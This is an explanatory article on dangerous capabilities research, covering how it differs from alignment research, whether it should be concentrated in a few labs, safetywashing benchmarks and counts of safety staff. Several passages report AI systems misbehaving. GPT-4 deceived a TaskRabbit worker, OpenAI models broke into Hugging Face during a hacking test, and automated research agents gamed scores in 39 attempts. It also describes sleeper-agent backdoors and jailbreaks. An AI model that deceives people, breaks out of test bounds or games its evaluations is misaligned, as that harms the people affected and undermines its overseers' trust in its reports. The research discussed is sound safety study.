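# Dangerous capabilities research in AI: should it be concentrated in a few labs?

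## What counts as dangerous capabilities research

"Dangerous capabilities research" can mean two kinds of work on artificial intelligence (AI). Some people mean research that makes the most advanced AI systems more capable, because they see the growing capability itself as the danger. Others mean deliberately bringing out, measuring or building a harmful ability in an AI system to learn about it. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how many organisations and people should do either, partly because both kinds of work share a name.

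### Models, labs and harmful abilities

The systems in question are general-purpose, so the same program can draft a letter, repair computer code and answer a question about chemistry. Developers train such a program rather than write it rule by rule. They feed enormous quantities of text and other data to a large network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") whenever the network makes mistakes. The result is called a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the computing power, data and labour for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few companies can afford that. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of general ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known.

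A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if somebody misused it or if the system acted against its operators' wishes. A lab can train a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design without meaning to, because training gives developers only loose control over what a model can do, as Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues explained in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and they listed nine kinds of ability that might contribute to it. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has categories for three: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement.

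Dangerous capabilities include those used in cyber attacks. A model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them is as useful to the engineers who repair the flaws as it is to criminals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

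It is hard to say how much a model helps someone make biological weapons, because libraries also contain facts about pathogens. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", the advantage a determined user gets from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Early models looked fairly harmless by that measure. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) describe two small studies in which people playing attackers planned no significantly better with a mid-2023 model than with a search engine. They rightly warned against drawing strong conclusions about later models from these results. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help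 novices make biological or chemical weapons. This does not show that a novice could make one, which would also take equipment and laboratory skill. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make the antidote or vaccine.

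Automated AI research, which OpenAI's framework calls "self-improvement", differs from the other capabilities because the worry is about what it could lead to, not deaths it would cause directly. Amazon warns in its safety policy, as quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), that automating AI research and development could speed up the arrival of models with greater weapons and hacking abilities. The leading labs are also trying to automate AI research, so the two senses of "dangerous capabilities research" are closest here.

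### Two kinds of work under one name

Frontier capabilities research is meant to make the most advanced general-purpose AI systems more able, or as able at lower cost. It includes larger training runs, better data, new algorithms, and work on a model after its initial training, which has lately become a bigger source of progress. Researchers are mostly trying to build something useful, and any harmful abilities develop along with the useful ones.

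In dangerous capability testing, researchers choose a harmful ability and check whether a model has it. The simplest test is an exam, such as a set of multiple-choice questions about virology. Pannu and colleagues describe two more demanding kinds: "red-teaming", where people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour, and trials that compare how well volunteers do a task with and without the model.

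This research depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may score low only because the tester prompted it poorly or the developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance. Testers want to know what a capable and patient wrongdoer could do with the model, so they try many phrasings, connect it to tools such as a search engine, and sometimes fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task.

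People fear the two kinds of work for different reasons. They fear frontier capabilities research because of its pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

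People worry that testing could cause accidents or leak knowledge. Shevlane and colleagues describe how knowledge can leak. A weapons programme may learn from a published result that something is possible. Someone else can train a model on a set of test questions, and criminals can use the same elicitation techniques as auditors. As for accidents, testers of GPT-4 had the model write deceptive messages to a real worker on the errand site TaskRabbit, and in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill.

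Debates about dangerous capabilities research should distinguish testing models for dangerous capabilities from frontier research that makes models more capable, because the two need different remedies. Secure facilities and unpublished results may limit leaks, but they do not slow a lab's progress. Slowing the training of new models does not get existing ones tested. A loosely worded ban on "dangerous capabilities research" might even stop the testers first, and they produce much of the evidence on whether frontier research should slow down.

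The line between them is not perfectly clean. An elicitation technique that exposes a hidden talent for hacking may also make the model a better programmer, and Shevlane and colleagues worry that a rival who sees strong test results will conclude that it has fallen behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. It seems best to sort a project by what its researchers set out to do and to ask about its side effects separately. (Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, has side effects of its own.)

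### The definitions on four examples

Finding a way to train a leading model to the same standard with half the computing power is frontier capabilities research, even if the resulting model is no more able than the last one and nobody has worked on a harmful ability. The lab can spend what it saves on a stronger model, and groups that could not afford to compete before may now be able to. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that good data and new algorithmic ideas can also produce state-of-the-art performance, so a regulator who watches only computing power will miss some of it. The paper also describes a case nearer the edge of the definition, in which Stanford researchers in 2023 spent less than $600 adapting a Meta model, using sample answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Such work spreads an existing ability, so it falls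 under the definition only to the extent that the cheap copy comes close to the best systems of its day.

The standard example of dangerous capability testing outside the frontier labs comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company. Organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak on how AI for drug discovery could be misused, which its scientists say they had never considered. To prepare, they changed software that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it favoured them. Within hours it had proposed some 40,000, including a known nerve agent and new structures predicted to be even more toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made any of the molecules. Urbina and colleagues, a team of company scientists and two outside co-authors, published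 the result in 2022 as a warning, withheld the operational detail, and called for measures including a hotline to the authorities. They also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but whether the new molecules are as poisonous as predicted remains untested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, makes this distinction. The experiment counts as dangerous capabilities research in only one of the two senses. The researchers deliberately brought out a dangerous capability to learn about it, but they used a specialised model that did not advance general AI. Anderljung and colleagues exclude such narrow models from "frontier AI" even when they are dangerous, and suggest more targeted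 regulation for them.

A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait so that they can study the trait. The term comes from biology, where scientists study a disease in mice to learn about it in people, as Hubinger explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024). His team at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models that inserted security holes into the code they wrote when the date appeared to be the following year. The team then tried to remove the behaviour with training methods meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, but the methods failed on these models. Hubinger thinks researchers can use such models to test any argument that an AI system is safe, and as concrete evidence of risk if no such argument can be found.

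This is dangerous capability testing in which researchers create what they study. One reader of *Model organisms of misalignment*, the proposal that set out this line of work, objected that such experiments mostly reveal what a model can do and what slips through training, and very little about what it "wants" to do. That objection matters more for interpreting the results than for classifying the work, which depends more on how the researchers make the model. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish ordinary fine-tuning of an existing model from work in which producing the dangerous capability would itself be a research contribution. They liken the latter to gain-of-function research in virology, which gives viruses new abilities in order to study them. If the model is also highly capable and general, such a project could count as frontier capabilities research too.

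A hospital system that marks possible tumours on scans falls outside both senses, however good it gets. It can hurt people by missing a tumour, but that harm comes from doing its job badly, and a dangerous capability is something a system does well. If the hospital's engineers adapt a general-purpose model to read scans, the adaptation is still ordinary medical software, though training the underlying model may well have been frontier research. The drug company's program was just as specialised and also had a medical purpose. Its use became dangerous capabilities research only when its owners set out to see what harm it could do.

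### Four meanings of "concentrated"

The word "concentrated" is also ambiguous. It can mean that few organisations do a kind of research, that only a small share of AI researchers do it, that the work happens at only a few secure sites, or that few people can see the results.

Capabilities research can be concentrated in very few organisations and still occupy most of the field's researchers. Imagine a field of 1,000 AI researchers in which one large lab employs 800, all of them on frontier capabilities research, while everyone else works on other things. This would reassure someone who fears that too many independent parties can each make a reckless decision, because only one organisation does the research. But it would alarm someone who thinks too much talent goes into making AI more powerful, since four-fifths of the field is doing that work.

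The number of sites where research happens can vary independently of the number of organisations doing it. Thirty universities could send their testers to one guarded facility, or a single company could run its tests from laptops on three continents. For sites, the important factors are how many copies of a model exist and who can access them. Training by a single organisation did not stop Meta's LLaMA model from spreading. In February 2023 Meta released the model's weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites.

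The group that sees the results can be larger or smaller than the group that does the work. Ball recounts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Anthropic judged the hacking ability of Mythos, a model it had trained, too dangerous for general release. The company nonetheless brought JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Microsoft and others into a project to repair the flaws that Mythos had found, so many organisations received the findings although only one did the training. The drug-discovery scientists let anyone read their findings but withheld the exact details of their method.

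### Concentrate, spread or stop

People who favour concentration want a small number of organisations to train the most capable models, usually under some government supervision. Anderljung and colleagues consider licences for deploying frontier AI and potentially for developing it, but do not say how many organisations should hold them. The extreme version is a single state-run programme, an AI "Manhattan Project". For testing, the equivalent view is that the riskiest experiments should happen at few sites and few people should know about them. Shevlane and colleagues say that research that creates new dangerous capabilities may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

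People who want dangerous capabilities research spread more widely distrust whoever would control it if it were concentrated. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects both nationalisation and a general licensing regime, calling the latter "too deep a concentration of power". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a critic of corporate concentration, grants that many of the labs' safety concerns are sincere. But he sees a conflict of interest, because cheaper open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) threaten the labs' business. He makes this argument in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, which cites a Mozilla estimate that such models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Supporters of spreading the research also want outside researchers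 and auditors to have real access to models for testing. Shevlane and colleagues want that too, so it is possible to favour spreading most testing while confining its most hazardous part.

The third position is that nobody should do the work. For frontier capabilities research, this means a halt in every lab and every country, at least until people know how to control what they are building. For testing, it means that no one should create harmful models, even for study. Unlike concentration, it exempts no one. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for the means to slow down, but not for a stop or a pause, so it does not take this position. Fist, Khan and colleagues do not take it either in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would have companies move resources away from the riskiest research if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, and they want to avoid any new regulatory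 apparatus likely to concentrate power in a small set of companies.

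## How it is told apart from alignment research

Anyone who wants to confine, spread or stop frontier capabilities research has to identify who is doing it, and people who call their work alignment research are the hardest to classify. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is usually a better product, so a lab can often describe the same experiment as either alignment or capabilities research. A capability externality is an advance in general AI ability that a safety project causes as a side effect, and much of the argument is about how large these externalities are.

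People use four tests to distinguish dangerous capabilities research from alignment research. They look at what the researchers intend, how a project changes the balance between safety and capability, the properties of the AI systems it produces, or whether a "safety" score simply rises with general ability.

### What the researchers intend

The simplest test is the purpose of the research. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same model with the same algorithm. One wants it to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, and the other wants it to solve harder mathematics problems. Their code might be identical apart from the training examples, but clearly only the first team is doing alignment research. The test also works before a project has any results.

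Classifying research by its purpose works badly when a sincere purpose has an unwelcome result. The researchers who developed training from human feedback wanted models that people could steer, and the technique later helped turn chatbots into a mass-market product. A safety purpose is also easy to claim. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, complain that readers accept work from safety teams as safety research by default, even when the same paper from another team would pass for ordinary capabilities research. They add that researchers have a reason to stress safety when they apply for grants, as do companies when the public or regulators are watching.

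### Whether safety gains on capability

Under another test, which is based on consequences, a project counts as alignment research if it helps safety more than it helps capability. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, traces the underlying idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* that people should speed up technologies that reduce risk and hold back those that increase it.

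The test suits defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, so a defence that works adds protection that larger models would not have brought anyway. The test is much harder to apply to basic science. The design of Hyena, an architecture meant to process long texts with less computation, drew partly on benchmarks from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The researchers who created those benchmarks could hardly have estimated that side effect in advance.

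"More" also needs a definition, because safety and capability have no common unit. One solution is to convert both into time. Suppose researchers need S more units of safety progress before anyone can safely run some very powerful system, and C more units of capability progress before anyone can build it. If safety advances at r_s units a year and capability at r_c, the safety work will take S/r_s years and the system will take C/r_c years. The time margin M is the difference:

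M = C/r_c − S/r_s

A project that adds Δs to safety and Δc to capability shortens both waits. The new margin is

M′ = (C − Δc)/r_c − (S − Δs)/r_s = M + Δs/r_s − Δc/r_c

The project therefore widens the margin only if Δs/r_s is greater than Δc/r_c. Both sides are in years, so they can be compared without deciding how much capability a unit of safety is worth.

If r_s = 1 and r_c = 100, a project with Δs = 0.1 and Δc = 1 saves the safety field 0.1 years and the capability field 0.01 years, so the margin grows by 0.09 years, or about a month. With a larger side effect of Δc = 20, the same project would bring the powerful system 0.2 years closer, and the margin would shrink by 0.1 years. The break-even point is Δc = 10.

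The rule permits the most capability research when safety research is slow. If r_s were 10 instead of 1, the original project would save safety researchers only 0.01 years and would break even. The arithmetic is sound, since a small field gains more from each contribution, but it also means that safety researchers can excuse more capability research as their field falls further behind.

The rule assumes that the project doesn't change the two rates, but a successful project might. Suppose there are ten years to go (C = 1,000) and a result excites investors enough to speed up the whole field by one per cent, raising r_c from 100 to 101. The powerful system then arrives another 0.099 years sooner. With the 0.01 years from the direct side effect, the total loss is 0.109 years, which is more than the 0.1 years gained and so reverses the answer.

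It also assumes that progress simply adds up. Some alignment problems may need decades of work in which each result depends on the one before. Extra progress elsewhere would not bring the last result any sooner, but its capability side effects would still count in full. Δs and Δc must also measure the difference from what would have happened without the project, so a discovery that a rival was about to publish scores close to zero on both. Even a project that widens the margin may not widen it enough, since a one-month gain makes little difference if safety is five years late.

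No one can measure r_s or r_c, let alone forecast Δc for an untried idea. The rule still helps researchers by showing which guess matters most. For a project that might attract a lot of money or imitators, that is usually the guess about its effect on r_c.

### Properties of systems before properties of research

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks that much of the confusion comes from using "alignment" and "capability" as labels for research. In his view they are primarily properties of AI systems. A system can be capable but badly aligned, or the reverse, and training can change both properties at once. For example, human feedback makes language models both more obedient and better at carrying out a task coherently, so research on it need not be classed as only one or the other.

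Ngo gives three reasons why the labels do not transfer well. Important discoveries have unexpected effects, much as the early study of the stars led to laws that govern objects on Earth. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks the problem is very hard may regard most existing work as useless or harmful. Finally, most machine-learning research is neither kind, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far, and Ngo calls this applications research. Comparing the number of alignment researchers with the number of all other AI researchers is therefore misleading.

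He does not expect people to give up the labels, so he offers a replacement definition with two scales. One runs from improving a model's average performance to preventing its worst behaviour, which may be rare or appear only when the model is unlikely to be caught. The other runs from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of a model's internal reasoning. Alignment research is close to the corner where people study internal reasoning with the worst case in mind, and making models larger is at the opposite corner.

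The approach works best for Ngo's comparison with cybersecurity. In principle all software engineers should write secure code, but in practice security suffers unless it is some team's main priority, and the people who do it well have different skills. However, his grid also includes work that has the right subject and attitude but could still have a dangerous side effect. He puts agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, right in the alignment corner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of that work, kept some of it secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

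### Whether the score just tracks ability

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace such arguments with measurement. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. If every larger model automatically scores higher on a safety benchmark, a lab can train a larger model and announce that it has made AI safer.

They collected the scores of dozens of language models on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a table B with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. After putting the columns on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its entry in B · PC₁. For the 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table.

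They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, counting safer results as higher scores, and calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the one for capability. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

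| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | States confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
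| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks that elicit harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. The computing power used in training predicted many of the scores almost as well as general ability did. Ren and colleagues point out that plausible arguments had been a poor guide to which benchmarks would track general ability. In ethics, for example, models seem to get better at knowing what is right as they scale, but not at behaving well.

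The method is most convincing on calibration, where two measures of the same property lead to opposite conclusions. The Brier score, a standard measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. It is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that becomes small whenever a model is highly accurate, so a better-informed model scores well even if it is no better at judging its own uncertainty. The square root of the calibration error alone has a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. A lab that reports Brier scores across several models can therefore present capability gains as safety progress, known as safetywashing, without intending to.

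But a benchmark's correlation with general ability doesn't determine how to classify a project that uses it. A researcher who trains one fixed model not to repeat misconceptions has made it more truthful, even though TruthfulQA scores rise with ability across different models. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the norm of holding the model fixed has historically been weak. They may be right about how companies behave, but that is a reason to check how each project used the benchmark, not to reclassify them all. They also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with ability.

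Later studies support the suspicion of safety scores but make the correlations look less reliable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

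Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models as agents and as judges of other agents' behaviour. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads a record of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Scores had a 0.71 correlation with general knowledge when correct decisions about unsafe and harmless records counted equally, but only 0.16 when the score was how often the model cleared a harmless record. The second correlation was 0.85 with nine models and fell as they added more. Two of their safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but not with eighteen (+0.02). Ren and colleagues tested more models, but all were from 2024 or earlier, so the measurement should be repeated before anyone bases a rule on a particular figure.

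The general point has held up better than the individual numbers. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. Other researchers have used the original data as intended. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), for example, uses it to choose safety benchmarks whose scores do not simply track capability.

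### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case that is hard to classify. People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. This lets researchers train for qualities like politeness or honesty that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

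In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defends his work on it from 2017 to 2020. He starts from the view that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve people, and he is not persuaded by arguments that the research did more harm than good. But he thinks alignment research has to address real alignment problems, and he rejects any vague association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment.

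His critics mostly object to the effect on investment. One of them, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, calls ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to that date and says it is not crazy to attribute $10 billion of investment to it. The same exchange includes a guess that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the $10 billion between 2% and 5% of the total. If capability research sped up in proportion and stayed that much faster, a system ten years away would arrive roughly two to six months sooner. This is closer to an upper limit, because extra money probably speeds up research less than proportionally and ChatGPT's success was not all due to RLHF. It is still large compared with the time most single alignment projects could save.

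A counterargument in another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway. The commenter thinks that if RLHF had never caught on, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. If Schulman's team would have invented RLHF anyway, both Δc and Δs are smaller, because alignment researchers would also have had it to study, perhaps a year or two later.

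The dispute is about what would have happened otherwise, which neither side can settle. The intention test clearly favours Christiano. The correlation test counts against much of the later work, because benchmarks of human preference correlate with capability, at 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. It seems fair to count the early experiments as alignment research with a large externality. Using the same technique in 2026 to make a product more popular is frontier capabilities research, regardless of the team's name.

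### Interpretability, data efficiency and oversight

Interpretability has a stronger claim to be alignment research, because someone who can read a model's internal reasoning might detect a harmful plan before the model acts on it. Ngo's definition favours it for this reason. But the same understanding could help a lab find and remove waste in its models. The correlation test can't be applied here, because Ren and colleagues left the field out for lack of established benchmarks. A researcher has to rely on the time margin and on judgement about each result. A method for detecting lies probably widens the margin, but a finding about which parts of a network do no useful work may well narrow it, and there is a reasonable case for not publishing such a finding.

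Data-efficient learning, which means getting a model to learn more from fewer examples, is ordinary capabilities research, and few people would put it on a safety agenda. But there is an argument that it helps alignment. If a model needs a vast number of examples to learn what people value, collecting them is slow and expensive, and a company in a race will be tempted to skip some of the work. A model that learns quickly needs less correction, but it also learns everything else quickly. Since r_c is the speed of the entire capability field, a general improvement in learning can have an enormous Δc, and the safety benefit would have to be correspondingly large. Most such projects belong with frontier capabilities research.

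Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, for instance by having one model criticise another. Ren and colleagues argue that GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets common in this research, are in effect capability benchmarks, and they conclude that many of the methods are repackaged ways to get better answers. Their criticism has some merit. Models that criticise other models have found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and cleaner data makes a model more capable.

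Their evidence is weaker against the experiments themselves. A typical oversight experiment tests whether a weak judge can reach the truth with help from a stronger model that might mislead it. Researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer alone, and hard science questions, such as those in GPQA, are convenient for that. A more able model raises the score on GPQA without making the judge any harder to fool. The relevant result is how much the oversight method helps when the judge and the stronger model stay the same. Higher accuracy alone does not show that a paper belongs to alignment research.

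### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents did the alignment research. The agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automated alignment researchers*, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the narrower problem of training strong models under weak supervision.

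*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a procedure in which five agents work in parallel on one failure. Each searches the literature, proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checks the code, the agent trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores the outcome on three to five benchmarks. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result. The agents see one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

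Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not fair, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

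This is plainly alignment research by intention. It also does well on the correlation test, because the agents worked on fixed models and could not improve a score by choosing a larger one. The monitor did not allow them to copy answers from a stronger model. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues found no cheating behind any of the methods they reported.

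The balance between safety and capability is less clear. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check is designed to catch safety training that damages a model, but it does not catch a capability externality, because a method that made the model safer and much more capable would pass. The check also covers only three abilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that accepted methods may have damaged others.

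The larger externality may come from the research agents themselves. Agents that can propose a method, train a model and raise its benchmark score could presumably do the same on a mathematics benchmark, and Anthropic has released the code. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to obtain. If automation doubled both r_s and r_c, it would halve both waits and therefore the margin between them. That would shrink any lead safety had, and would help only if safety were already behind, by reducing how far behind it was.

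Some people go further and argue that making AI systems better at research contributes to alignment, since the systems can then work on the problem. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* opposes making this a priority now. The August experiment provides some evidence for each side. The agents did useful work, and in about 60 hours a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, brought an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the alignment score of the released version (closing 65% of the gap, against 72% for the released version). But the agents needed people to supply the benchmarks. The report was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later title, with "well-characterized" in place of "reliably", describes the result better. The experiment provides little evidence about failures that no one has yet learned to measure, where more able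 researchers would be most valuable.

### Which test a staffing rule could use

A rule might require at least a fifth of a lab's researchers to work on alignment. An outsider would need to be able to check compliance while the work was still going on, and a manager should not be able to comply by renaming a team. The time-margin rule cannot meet these conditions, because its inputs are guesses about the future and a lab could defend almost any project by choosing a small Δc. It is still the best guide for a researcher deciding what to work on or publish, who has no reason to cheat.

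Ngo's scales also suit individuals and funders better than they suit a staffing rule, because two honest people could disagree about whether a project concerns the worst case. His category of applications research would still improve such a rule, because without it a lab could change its staffing ratio by hiring or dismissing people who build narrow products.

Purpose is the most workable basis for the distinction, provided that the rule relies on something firmer than a mission statement. An auditor could ask what result the lab expects from a team and how it judges the team's success. A team that is expected to raise a model's Chatbot Arena rating does capabilities work, while one that is expected to make a given model resist more jailbreaks does safety work. The auditor could check the chosen target by measuring its correlation with general capabilities, and would have to repeat the measurement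 as new models appear. For interpretability and other fields without good benchmarks, someone would have to read the research plans. This approach would be too loose for a law that bans restricted research, but it could support a lab's own commitment or a funder's condition.

Even a well-drafted staff quota may soon be a poor measure of how a lab divides its research. In the August experiment, the agents produced and tested 1,601 methods, and the lab could have set the same agents to work on capabilities without reassigning any employees. A rule for such a lab would need to cover how it divides its computing power as well as its staff.

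## How many researchers do each kind of work

Any rule about how a lab divides its researchers needs a count of how many do each kind of work, and the leading labs do not publish one. Outsiders estimate it from staff profiles, websites and conference papers, and they get widely different figures, mainly because they count different people.

### The estimate of 300 to 1

A 2023 estimate put the number of alignment researchers at about 300 and the number of people working on capabilities at 100,000, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. The 300 came from a 2022 count of full-time technical safety researchers. The 100,000 was a guess that relied on attendance at a single machine-learning conference, which drew 30,000 people in 2021. The gap was smaller at OpenAI, where about seven of the roughly 400 people worked on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

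The 100,000 figure is the weaker one because it covered nearly everyone in machine learning, including the many people building narrow products, which Ngo would class as applications research. The estimate is good evidence that the alignment field was tiny in 2023, but it is a poor guide to how many people were making the most advanced models more capable.

### Counting safety organisations

The person who made the 2022 count repeated it in September 2025. The new totals were about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. The technical field appears to have been growing by about 21% a year since 2010, a rate that would double it in under four years.

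The list was compiled by finding organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, then estimating each one's staff from its website. Readers found errors in both directions. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, but a researcher there put the figure at about 18. He added that the list omits many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that only perhaps a quarter of the 25 people credited to it worked on relevant questions. The table also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The total is best understood as the staff of known safety organisations, and the number of people doing safety research is probably higher.

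MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, paid for a more thorough count in spring 2026 and planned to publish the results later that year. The contractor who gathered the data describes the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). One man appeared in a senior position at four organisations because he had helped to fund many of them. Contractors were easy to miss, and the count omitted the one who gathered the data. Some organisations work on AI only part of the time. Non-Trivial, for example, supports young researchers in global health, climate and other fields, and spends perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort on AI risk.

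### Safety staff inside four frontier labs

For an article in Mint, a columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI for figures on their staff. The companies declined, so Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

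Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly. It looked for them even among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay for reports of software flaws. It also counted people who keep AI tools secure or try to stop chatbots from causing psychosis in users. This work is useful, but much of it is not alignment research. The 2025 list of safety organisations, which was narrower, included only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. Anthropic's growth may explain some of the difference, but Glass.ai's wider definition probably explains more.

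OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimate was too low, but declined to give a better one. Anthropic said it embeds safety in all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". This is plausible, because someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may never mention safety on LinkedIn. But a company that treats safety as part of every team's job can also count almost anybody as safety staff. Outsiders cannot tell how far off the estimate is without seeing what work each employee does.

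The share depends heavily on the definition. In the table below, the 373 and the 11,000 come from Glass.ai, and the other numbers are illustrative assumptions.

| People who count as safety staff | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 373 on Glass.ai's list | 11,000 employees | 3.4% |
| 746, if Glass.ai missed half of them (assumed) | 11,000 employees | 6.8% |
| All 373 | 3,000 research staff (assumed) | 12.4% |
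| 223, without 150 people in security and product safety (assumed) | 3,000 research staff (assumed) | 7.4% |

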